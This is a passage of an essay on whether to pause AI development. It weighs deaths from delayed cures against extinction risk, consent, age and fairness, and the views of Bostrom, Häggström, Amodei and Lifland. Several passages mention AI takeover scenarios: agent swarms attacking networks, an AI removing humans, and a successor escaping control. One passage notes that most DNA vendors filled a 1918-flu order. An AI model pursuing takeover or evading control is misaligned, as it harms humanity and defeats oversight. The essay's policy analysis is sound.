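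New technologies are a bigger problem. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future man-made dangers add up to about 8 percent this century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. That is still only about a twelfth of McAleese's one point, but the risk may not be spread evenly. Some writers want to build superintelligence first so that it can protect humanity from the other dangerous technologies. McAleese replies that this leaves less time to make superintelligence safe, and that governments could slow down the other technologies too.

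Binder's 2021 timing model shows how to weigh the two. If λ is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, and s(t) is the chance that a launch in year t goes well, the chance of getting through both dangers is

e^(−λt) × s(t)

Humanity should launch when this is highest. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year. That is one percentage point in the first year, which matches McAleese's guess. If λ is 0.08 percent, humanity should wait about 127 years and launch when the risk is just under 4 percent. If λ is 1 percent, it should wait about 20 years and launch when the risk is 33 percent. These waits suit only someone who cares almost entirely about humanity's survival.

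The researcher who argued with Barnett worried about a less direct danger. If the United States were already acting strongly to make AI safe, the researcher thought there might be about a 1 percent chance each year of a war or some other shock. Even without killing everyone, such a shock could do lasting harm by leaving powerful AI in the hands of less careful people. This is why the researcher wanted 0.1 points of extra safety for each year of delay instead of 0.002, and it gives even the most safety-minded people a reason to see waiting as risky.

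### How a pause could fail

The discussion so far applies to a delay that goes as planned. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing AI's benefits.

A pause could come too early. If nothing seems to change, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. (Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says the sponsorship doesn't affect his views.) Even if he is right, a one-year pause now would postpone the dangerous systems by a year, as long as development resumed where it left off. But researchers would spend that year studying less advanced models than they could during a later pause.

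Another problem is that AI development continues somewhere else. Decker argues that careful companies need a lead over their rivals to take precautions, such as more monitoring or stopping when something looks dangerous. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Irving tries to limit this problem by having the company resume training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. It would then lose part of its lead but not keep falling further behind. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were pausing too, which companies are not used to doing.

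Bostrom likes this kind of voluntary pause best, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself once a competitor catches up. For the same reason, it can't last long. He says nobody can tell which company is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years would probably need an agreement with China, since America's lead is much shorter than that. But under an agreement, some countries might cheat in secret or accuse each other of cheating, and a system strong enough to catch cheaters could push the world toward totalitarian control.

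A government might also exempt its military from the delay. AI research would then move from companies to secret defense projects, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. Bostrom thinks this could make it easier for a small group to seize power, and that the people in charge might be worse at alignment. An international ban that covered military systems would avoid some of these problems, if inspectors could enforce it.

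AI could also improve suddenly when the pause ended. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, a company that resumed training after ten years could use 32 times as much for the same money. Society would have had no experience with the models in between. McAleese worries that cheap hardware would also let many more organizations build superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team. In the worst case, anyone could build it on a personal computer. Limits on chips and on research into better algorithms would reduce the danger, but they would make the pause harder to enforce.

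Finally, governments might never lift the pause. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off a dip in cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the danger would be immediate and the benefits further off, so it would be tempting to wait a little longer. The people in charge at any given time might also be fairly young and healthy, and so have good reason to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single company or international body controlled the decision.

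If AI would stop aging, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters a great deal to people alive today. Suppose that after a pause, launching the AI would have a 90 percent chance of going well and giving people 1,400 more years of life. A 5 percent chance that the launch never happened would then reduce their life expectancy by about as much as a 4-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. That would cancel most of the benefit of a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by 5 points.

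Grace doubts that a stop would last extremely long. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe, and that those who insist on building it now seem to assume later generations would be less able to decide for themselves. wolajacy expects a pause to scare off investors, and thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk and that now may be the best chance anyone will get to develop it.

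A loss of investment would be a good reason to expect AI progress to recover slowly, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop permanently. Investors have lost interest in AI before and returned, and chips would keep improving in the meantime. If the computing a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, the same spending would buy 100 times as much after about 17 years. Most 80-year-olds would die before a 17-year delay ended, while most 20-year-olds would get the new medicine at 37.

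## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Bostrom's comparison between launching a superintelligence and operating on a patient with heart disease leaves out the patient's right to refuse. Nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. For the comparison to fit, the surgeon would have to operate on eight billion people at once without asking most of them. The surgeon would also have personal reasons to go ahead, since Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. Even if his formula gave the right launch date, somebody would still need the authority to choose it.

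### Does everyone have to agree?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passenger whether to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström complains that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, unlike the driver, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives his products might endanger. He also notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

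The example is a little unfair because saving five minutes is a trivial benefit. If the passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping might be sensible, but the choice would still belong to the people in the car.

Häggström doesn't think every person on Earth must agree. In medicine, informed consent means patients who understand a treatment can refuse it. If everyone had the same right over large engineering projects, a single person could veto any of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks a weaker rule shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals couldn't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says the least we should require is consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

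Even if 70 percent of the world agreed to the risk, about 2.5 billion people would face a danger they had not accepted. About three in ten people are under 18 and couldn't vote in most countries, though they have the most years to lose. There is also no world election in which to ask the question. A majority vote would therefore be imperfect permission, but a decision by a few companies has the same problems and less support.

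In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that people who object on principle to risking other people's lives are hypocritical. Drivers might run somebody over, and anyone who talks to a friend might pass on the flu. We don't ask permission for these risks, so Decker thinks the argument must be about the size of the risk.

He is right that we can't require consent for every small risk. But traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, while a 1 percent chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, or about 70 years of traffic deaths. Driving is also a better example of collective consent than of acting without consent, because drivers expose each other to similar risks, benefit from the same roads, and have to follow speed limits and licensing rules that elected governments can change.

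Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, such as a one in 10^30 chance that a new model would end civilization. A one in a million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks deserves serious weight, though he isn't sure it would make launching the model wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 percent because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

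Supporters of speed can ask who consented to a pause, since most of the people who died during it would never have had a say in how quickly AI should develop. Häggström can answer that a pause leaves people with dangers they already face, whereas a launch adds a new one. That is a reason to wait by default when nobody has voted, but not to ignore a vote for speed. If a well-informed majority chose to launch next year at a 10 percent risk, Häggström's demand for consent would be met, even if he thought the decision reckless.

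### What people want and what is good for them

Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly counts how long and how well people would live and leaves out much of what they want. He suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects the person to dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 20 percent, or even 1 percent.

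This is a guess rather than a survey finding. His 2025 paper cites one American and one British poll, which he thinks suggest that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence. But someone can want slower AI in general and still accept some risk for a cure for Alzheimer's. To find out how much, a pollster would have to present people with specific odds and benefits, and explain that waiting a few years might improve the odds. The answers might depend heavily on the wording, since few people have thought about living for centuries.

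Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people's stated wishes may differ from their narrow self-interest because they may care about other people or future generations, disagree about how dangerous AI is, or misunderstand what would be good for them. He argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This seems reasonable for families, but many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and few have an equally strong wish for it to end.

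Häggström thinks it would be paternalistic to launch AI after people had said no, on the grounds that a calculation showed it was good for them. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a critic by saying that patients make the final decision about surgery, and that working out the trade-offs can help them decide. This is a good answer, because a doctor who calculates the best date for an operation does nothing wrong unless she operates without asking.

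Bostrom's broader defense is that he was examining one moral view, not recommending a policy. Häggström calls the passage that sets aside future generations "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without answering for it. The defense works for the equations, in which Bostrom calculates what follows if only living people count. It works less well for the conclusion, where he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that condition, and offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as practical advice. When another critic predicted that people would quote the paper without its caveats, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

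### Who gains from speed?

A single launch date can't suit everyone, because people differ in how likely they are to die while waiting. Suppose the yearly risk of dying is 0.1 percent at age 33, 1 percent at 60 and 10 percent at 87, which fits a risk that doubles every eight years. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe at launch starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's timing model, adjusted for these ages, then gives a best wait of about 22 years for the 33-year-old, 10 years for the 60-year-old and three months for the 87-year-old. The table shows each person's chance of living until the launch and surviving it.

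| Age now | Launch in 3 months | Launch in 10 years | Launch in 22 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 51% | 81% | 89% |
| 60 | 51% | 70% | 49% |
| 87 | 50% | 17% | 0.1% |

Launching on the date that is best for the 33-year-old means almost certain death for the 87-year-old. Launching in three months gives the 87-year-old an even chance of survival but reduces the 33-year-old's chance by more than a third.

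Bostrom thinks these conflicts favor an earlier launch if we give priority to the worst off, meaning that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. The old and sick have less time to wait for better odds. Poor and unhappy people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life, but Bostrom says a gap remains.

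How much this matters depends on how many people are badly off and how much extra weight they get. Suppose one person in 50 is 87, roughly the share of the world's population aged 80 or over, and the rest are evenly divided between 33 and 60. Launching in three months would then beat launching in ten years only if the 87-year-olds' chances counted at least about 36 times as much as everyone else's. A modest priority for the very old would therefore barely change the launch date, though sick and poor people would add to the number who want an earlier one.

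The argument also assumes that the worst off would get the medicine. Covid vaccines were slow to reach poor countries, which gives some reason to doubt this. Someone who never got the new treatments or any of the new wealth would face the same risk of extinction without any of the benefits. Bostrom leaves aside the question of which countries would benefit most.

The sickest people may die before a cure reaches them, even if AI is launched without delay. By Bostrom's formula, a patient with about a year to live should want to launch once the risk is below 90 percent, and could reasonably see a moratorium as a death sentence. But this assumes the cure arrives with the AI. If the cure took 8.4 years to get through trials, as in the earlier example, a patient whose risk of dying stayed that high would have about a 1 in 4,400 chance of living to receive it. The people who gain most from speed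 are those who will be close to death when the cures arrive, and many of them are healthy today.

### Who counts as worst off?

Priority for the worst off could also favor the young. It favors the old if we count people as badly off when they have few years left, but it favors children if we count people as badly off when they have lived only a few years so far.

Bostrom finds total lifespan a more plausible basis than current age for deciding who has the stronger claim to more years of life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for being younger. Measured by total lifespan, their claims are equal. In rich countries, he suggests, people now around 80 may have the shortest total lifespans, because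 younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. Counting total lifespan would therefore favor an earlier launch there. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die.

However, Bostrom decides who is worst off by asking how long people would live without superintelligence. The answer changes if we ask who ends up with the shortest life. An 87-year-old who dies during a ten-year pause has lived at least 87 years, whereas a failed launch would kill every child on Earth. Someone who wants above all to prevent very short lives would have a strong reason to wait.

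Bostrom considers another view that favors the young, which he calls the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup can't hold any more water. He agrees that it would make the best delay significantly longer. It has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. With the death rates above, a 33-year-old can expect to live about 34.5 of the 37 years before turning 70. After a successful launch, that would rise to about 36.5. If only the years before 70 counted, and they were no better than now, the 33-year-old should reject a launch with an extinction risk above about 6 percent, compared with Bostrom's limit of 97 percent for the average person.

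He answers that people who hold this view confuse age with the problems that usually come with it. Old people today often have several illnesses, constant pain and few surviving friends, so extra years may seem unattractive. He sees no reason why life would stop being valuable at 70 if medicine restored their health and kept their friends alive. This is convincing against the strict version of the view, since few people would call the sudden death of a happy, healthy 71-year-old a minor loss. A milder version, in which each extra decade is worth somewhat less, is harder to dismiss, though Bostrom's models of risk aversion already allow for something like it.

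He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Researchers asked how much of a remaining year the patients would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to trade away time. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

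The study is good evidence that many old people value their remaining time, even in poor health. But it weakens Bostrom's claim that they have less to lose. Someone who won't give up more than one month in 12 for excellent health is treating a year in their current health as at least 92 percent as good as a healthy one. Better health alone would fall far short of making that person's life twice as good, which is the improvement Bostrom assumes in some of his models. We can't infer from the patients' reluctance to give up even a few weeks whether they would risk everything for another thousand years. The mistakes made by people who answered for the patients are a reason to ask old people directly instead of assuming that they would take the gamble.

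### A 97 percent chance that everyone dies

In footnote 21 of his paper, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader thought this clarification undermined much of the argument. Almost everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live another 1,400 years, but doing so would raise average life expectancy by the same amount as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

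The reader then argued that the launch is even worse than the killing. The killing would leave about 250 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. So anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the killing, and anyone who rejects the killing should reject the launch too. The reader also tried to rule out other explanations for our horror at the killing. If choosing the victims seems unfair, they could be chosen at random, and if separating families seems cruel, whole families could be chosen together.

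Bostrom replied that holding a lottery and killing the losers might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress isn't, even if the consequences were equally good. He added that a random choice would give people equal chances but very unequal results. Both differences seem real. The lottery involves somebody deliberately killing billions of people so that others can live longer, whereas nobody intends the deaths in a failed launch and no survivors benefit from them. We can therefore condemn the lottery without having to condemn the launch.

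But the lottery is horrible partly because the victims never agreed to it. If all 8.3 billion people had freely entered, it would still be a terrible idea, but it would be less like mass murder. This objection applies equally to a launch that nobody voted for. The comparison shows that a gain in average life expectancy can't make a launch acceptable by itself, though it doesn't prove that taking a 97 percent risk is wrong.

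It also applies at lower risks. In Bostrom's main example, people launch the AI at a risk of 18.6 percent. A lottery with the same risk would kill 1.5 billion people, and most of us would still refuse to hold it, even though life expectancy would rise enormously.

Humanity can carry on after a delay in AI but not after extinction. Anyone who thinks a chance of everyone dying is worse than the certain death of some people should therefore favor a pause even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

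### Does blocking a cure harm people?

Barnett says that if he got cancer, anyone who had stopped others from developing the cure in time would have harmed him. In an online exchange with him in 2026, one critic disagreed, saying that a cancer patient might sue a factory whose chemicals caused the disease, but wouldn't sue a scientist who retired a year short of finding the cure, or an agency that turned down the scientist's grant. In the critic's view, the disease harmed the patient, even if the patient is angry with the scientist or the agency.

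Barnett answered by comparing a government that enforces a pause to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force is the reason. A surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation would harm the patient without using force. And forcing a scientist to retire would harm the scientist, not the patients whom later discoveries might have saved.

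The critic's examples suggest that it matters whether the patient already has a claim to the help. A patient on the operating table has a surgeon, an agreed treatment and a good reason to expect the surgeon to finish. Nobody yet has a claim to a drug that hasn't been invented. Banning the sale of an existing drug that works would be much closer to the gunman's act than pausing the training of AI models that might one day help to find one. But patients would die in either case, and Barnett thinks that matters more than whether they had a claim to the drug.

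The critic cared about the word because people usually demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help. He or she suggested saying that regulation "carries a cost of human lives", which doesn't imply that regulators are to blame, and noted that Bostrom also writes about costs rather than harm.

But if harm needs a stronger justification, the same rule should apply to launching AI. A company that knowingly released a system that might kill everyone would resemble the factory at least as much as a pause resembles the gunman. Suppose we count a death that someone causes as three times as bad as one they fail to prevent. If both a failed launch and a pause cause deaths, the extra weight cancels out, and a year's delay still has to remove about 0.76 percentage points of risk to break even. If only the launch causes deaths, 0.25 points are enough. Calling a pause harmful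 therefore helps Barnett's side only if a pause is more clearly harmful than releasing a dangerous AI, which is hard to believe.

### People with a personal stake

People who have lost a parent have come to different views on how fast AI should be developed. Amodei sees medical progress as more urgent because of his father's death. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, calls the promise of a cure "incredibly powerful and seductive" and gives that as a reason to examine it closely.

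Emma Pierson, the AI professor who wrote about her cancer risk in The Atlantic in June 2026, has more at stake than most critics of fast AI, but she hopes the industry's next models will disappoint. One in four women with her mutation develop breast cancer by age 40, and her mother, who also carries it, was diagnosed at 45. Pierson, who was 35 when she wrote the essay, learned of the mutation at 20. Around that time she met Amodei, then a researcher working on early cancer detection, who became her mentor.

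She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, so she sees a less stark choice between a cure and safety than the essay's title suggests. Most AI experts in a survey she advised also expected slower progress than AI company leaders do. She thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they already have, including chatbots that let her students analyze medical data by describing what they want in plain English. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if its only result were a cure for cancer.

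Pierson worries about everything else the systems would do. She describes the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company at first prevented from answering most basic questions about biology, fearing someone would use it to make a biological weapon. For a time, this made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. Pierson takes no side on whether they overreacted, but concludes that institutions aren't ready for such rapid releases. The episode also shows that developing AI faster doesn't always get better tools to medical researchers sooner, because companies or governments may have to restrict dangerous ones.

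Pierson's essay shows that someone can have a strong personal interest in a cure and still want AI to slow down. It can't show that most patients agree with her, and a patient who expected a cure soon might reasonably feel that she was risking other people's lives. Pierson could decide for herself whether to have her ovaries removed, and another woman with the same mutation could have decided differently, but they can't each choose when superintelligence is launched.

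## Why do people who expect the same breakthroughs disagree about pausing?

In 2023, after the first prominent calls for a moratorium on AI, Twitter user Josh Cason objected that people with a terminal illness couldn't wait out a pause. The journalist Kelsey Piper wanted AI to slow down, but she thought the objection deserved a serious answer. She accepted most of what supporters of faster AI development say about medicine. If AI could do everything that top biomedical researchers do, she wrote, the world would go from having tens of thousands of such researchers to having hundreds of millions. A cure for cancer that human scientists would have found in 2200 might then arrive within years.

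Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. People in their early nineties have roughly a 20 percent chance of dying each year. If the cures were five years away, about one in three would live to see them, and a one-year pause would reduce this to about one in four. Piper still asked for a slowdown, because the risk of a catastrophe that nobody could recover from seemed too high.

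She pointed out that the hopes and the fears both depend on people being able to build minds that can do everything humans can and much more. Matthew Barnett makes the same observation but argues for speed. He says that almost every account of how AI might kill everyone assumes it would be extraordinarily capable. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, for example, AI quickly invents molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett replies that people could use the same machines to cure aging, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should also take the deaths from delay seriously.

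Piper does take the medical breakthroughs seriously, but she and Barnett disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would help. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a delay would hardly reduce the risk. Piper thinks the danger is high if researchers make little progress on safety, but is optimistic about what they could do with much more time. They also differ on what to do when in doubt, since Barnett presumes that people should be free to innovate. But he accepts that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk enough, so he might well support a pause if he agreed with Piper about the facts.

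Some people who build AI disagree with Barnett that the risk is very low. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

### What faster progress changes

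If AI would bring rapid medical breakthroughs, each year of delay would lead to more deaths. But the number of deaths from a short pause depends little on how many decades of research AI would save. Suppose AI would cure cancer in 2040. A one-year pause would postpone the cure to 2041 and lead to about ten million deaths, roughly the number of people cancer kills in a year now. That is true whether human researchers would have found the cure in 2060 or in 2200. Their date matters only if the pause might never end, because people might then wait an extra 20 or 160 years for the cure. So Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a short pause.

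Faster progress also leaves less time to respond to problems. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a law that took three years to pass would come after 30 years' worth of change at today's pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

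For some people, the prospect of rapid breakthroughs is the main reason to slow down. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) predicts "enormous technological progress packaged into an extremely short period of time" and warns that society may be too fragile to absorb it. It also warns that competition and debt may push the leading AI companies to rush. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies made a similar case in a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They present slowing down as a way to get AI's benefits rather than a sacrifice of them, saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to realize AI's potential (quoted in Reece, 2026).

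AI might speed up safety research as well as medicine, which would favor a short pause late in development over a long one now. If advanced AI made safety researchers ten times as productive, a one-year pause after it arrived would produce as much research as a ten-year pause beforehand, and would delay the cures by a tenth as long. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this idea among the arguments against slowing AI, since people might do better to get close to the risky system first if safety work goes best just before they build it. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause relies on the same idea.

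However, safety research may not speed up as much as biology. Biologists can test a drug that an AI proposes by giving it to patients and seeing whether they recover. If an AI proposed a way to keep its successor under control, researchers might not find out whether it worked until the successor was powerful enough to do great harm. Lifland calls the AI companies' plans to use AI for safety research "nebulous". Someone who expects AI to transform medicine but not safety research has less reason to save the pause for the end.

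### Do cures and dangers arrive together?

Charles Jones, like Barnett, thinks large benefits and large risks from AI are likely to come together. This is a good reply to people who think AI could easily kill everyone but could never cure cancer, and to people who think the reverse. But it's a claim about what AI would be able to do, and a lot has to happen before an ability leads to actual benefits or harms.

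Some harms may require less ability than the cures. Copying a known virus is probably easier than repairing an aging body, so AI might help a terrorist well before it could help most 90-year-olds. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an essay by Amodei, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a finding that worried Amodei: 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the 1918 flu sequence. Amodei thinks the world has been fairly safe partly because people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the skill, and AI could give it to them.

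A cure also has to be tested, approved and manufactured, and patients have to trust it enough to take it. Someone who wants to hurt people can skip nearly all of these steps. Covid spread around the world within about three months, while the first vaccines took almost eleven months to reach the public. Attacks on computers could be faster still. Amodei fears that a swarm could take over the internet in the next 6 to 12 months, whereas in the earlier example where AI speeds up only discovery, a new drug would take 8.4 years to reach patients.

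Supporters of speed can reply that AI would also get cures to patients faster. One reader of Piper's essay suggested that AGI might learn to verify drugs without human trials, and that this would persuade regulators to change their rules or patients to buy the drugs where that was already legal. The reader also imagined how 100 million very competent planners could have helped produce and deliver Covid vaccines. Some of this seems plausible, especially the planning. But patients would have to trust an AI before taking a drug on its advice without human trials, and the safety debate is about whether people can trust AI.

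The harms people fear from AI face obstacles, as the cures do. Amodei says the best objection to his fears about biological weapons is that most people who would want to use one are disturbed and erratic, so they might not do it even if they could. An AI trying to get rid of humans would need a way to keep its power stations running afterwards. Harms probably would come faster than cures, but this is much clearer for cyberattacks than for human extinction.

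An AI can cure diseases only if it is capable, does what its users want, and has users who want something good. A capable AI could cause a disaster if just one of the other two conditions fails. Making AI more capable therefore increases both the good and the harm it could do, but doesn't by itself make the good outcome more likely.

None of this reduces the harm a pause would do, but it affects how much people could achieve during one. *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei's list of defenses against a biological attack, which includes air purification, protective equipment and systems that detect outbreaks early. People could install most of these without better AI, but it would take time and money, and they might not use a pause to do it. Mowshowitz complains that they are doing very little of it now, and that Moderna has stopped work on mRNA vaccines because it was worried about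 getting approval.

### How long a pause would be worthwhile?

The table combines two forecasts for medicine with two levels of risk. In the faster forecast, AI would prevent every death, and a year's delay has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.76 percentage points to break even. In the slower one, AI would prevent half of deaths and each year of delay would set medicine back by 0.4 years, so 0.15 points are enough. The risk levels are 20 percent, which is within the range Amodei gave in 2023, and 2 percent, which Barnett used in his calculation. People stop waiting when another year would lower the risk by less than the break-even amount.

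| Medicine | Risk at the start | Best pause if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best pause if the risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 9 years | 4 years |
| Fast | 2% | None | 5 months |
| Slower | 20% | 25 years | 6 years |
| Slower | 2% | 3 years | 3 years |

These rough figures include only people alive today, give every death equal weight and are based on the assumption that nothing else goes wrong during the pause. Counting future generations would make all the pauses longer.

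If the risk is 20 percent and falls slowly, expecting rapid medical progress shortens the best pause from 25 years to nine. Someone like Piper should reach roughly this conclusion if she counts only people alive today. At this level of risk, people who disagree about how fast medicine will advance can both favor a pause and differ only about its length. If the risk is 2 percent, expecting rapid medical progress rules out a pause unless safety improves very quickly. So people who share the same medical forecast can reasonably disagree about whether to pause at all.

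If Barnett and Jones are right that benefits and risks come together, the second and third rows are the least likely. In the second, AI is powerful enough to prevent every death but hardly dangerous, and in the third, it is very dangerous but much less useful. In the two remaining rows, with slow progress on safety, the best pause is nine years for the more powerful AI and three for the less powerful one. The more powerful AI is ten times as risky, but a year's delay leads to only about five times as many deaths. If the risk had also been five times as high, the best pause would have been about three years in both cases. The link between benefits and risks therefore doesn't in itself favor speed or delay, because the best pause depends on whether more capable AI increases the danger or the number of lives it could save by a larger factor.

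No pause in the last column is longer than six years, so people who expect AI to speed up safety research dramatically should want a fairly short pause, whatever they think about medicine. They should also want the pause to start only once that AI exists.

### How Amodei came to favor slowing down

Amodei's views changed a good deal during 2026, but his hopes for medicine barely changed. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described his optimistic 2024 essay as a picture of a civilization that had already dealt with AI's risks, which were the subject of the new essay. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser would say about it.

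Amodei still expected a century of progress in a decade, but he now thought the speed would bring problems of its own. For example, rapid advances in biology might make lives much longer, which could make people unstable or hungry for power. Mowshowitz thinks this fear is closer to science fiction than anything prominent that AI's critics have said, and he answers that the alternative to longer lives is a death rate of 100 percent. He is more worried about AI than Amodei is, but on this point at least, he is more enthusiastic about what it might do for medicine.

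In January Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought the democracies could at most deny China advanced chips and use some of the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully. He favored limited rules, and said stronger ones would have to wait for better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

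Harlan Stewart, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, objected that this reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should assume the situation might be very dangerous until it had enough evidence otherwise. Now Amodei wanted evidence of danger before he would support drastic action. The change matters a great deal if evidence of danger is likely to come late, because AI developers would already have gone ahead by the time it arrived.

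By September, the cyberattacks by a swarm of AI agents and AI's growing role in building its successors had persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, even though his forecast for medicine had not changed. He mentioned that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years earlier. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

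In the second part of the essay, on November 30, Amodei said he had started out as a biologist looking for better treatments and had moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than anything else. He gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

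The benefits are the weakest of these reasons, because they are also a reason not to slow down. A slowdown that delays the cures by two years leads to about as many deaths as a two-year halt. If Amodei supports a slowdown despite the benefits it would delay, those benefits alone can't rule out a halt. His case against a pause must therefore rest mainly on China and on how hard it is to make AI safe.

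Amodei says much less about how he knows that AI can be made safe. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is surely true, but it doesn't show how small they can make the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position, since Anthropic's strategy of leading the race while setting a good example would make no sense otherwise. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their effects on the economy and society. They disagree about whether the same approach would work for superintelligence.

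### Where Amodei's critics disagree with him

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects AI to become at least as powerful as Amodei expects. It models the arrival of systems that could do nearly all white-collar work better than top experts, so underestimating AI doesn't explain its support for a pause. Lifland, who replied to Amodei the day after the second part appeared, wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind.

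They disagree first about how much a year or two of extra safety work would achieve. Amodei expects it to achieve far more than Lifland does. Amodei has promised to stop if AI can't be built safely, so he would move towards a pause if he came to share Lifland's lower estimate. Lifland might be satisfied with a modest slowdown by American companies if he shared Amodei's estimate, since the slowdown might not need to last longer than their lead.

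They also disagree about how to handle China. Amodei mainly wants to keep chips away from it while seeking whatever cooperation is possible, whereas Lifland's long slowdown would probably need an agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about the US acting alone, because he argues that its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a lead of a few months.

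A proposal from Lifland's colleagues allows a rough test of this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use less of their computing power to make models more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64 to 19 percent. If every American company did this and Chinese companies kept using 64 percent, the United States would still have about 2.7 times as much computing power working on more capable AI as China. But if four American companies split the American total equally and China put all its computers into one project, each American company would have only about two-thirds as much as the Chinese project. Parrack considers this objection himself, and it seems serious, though China would have to be willing and able to pool its computers.

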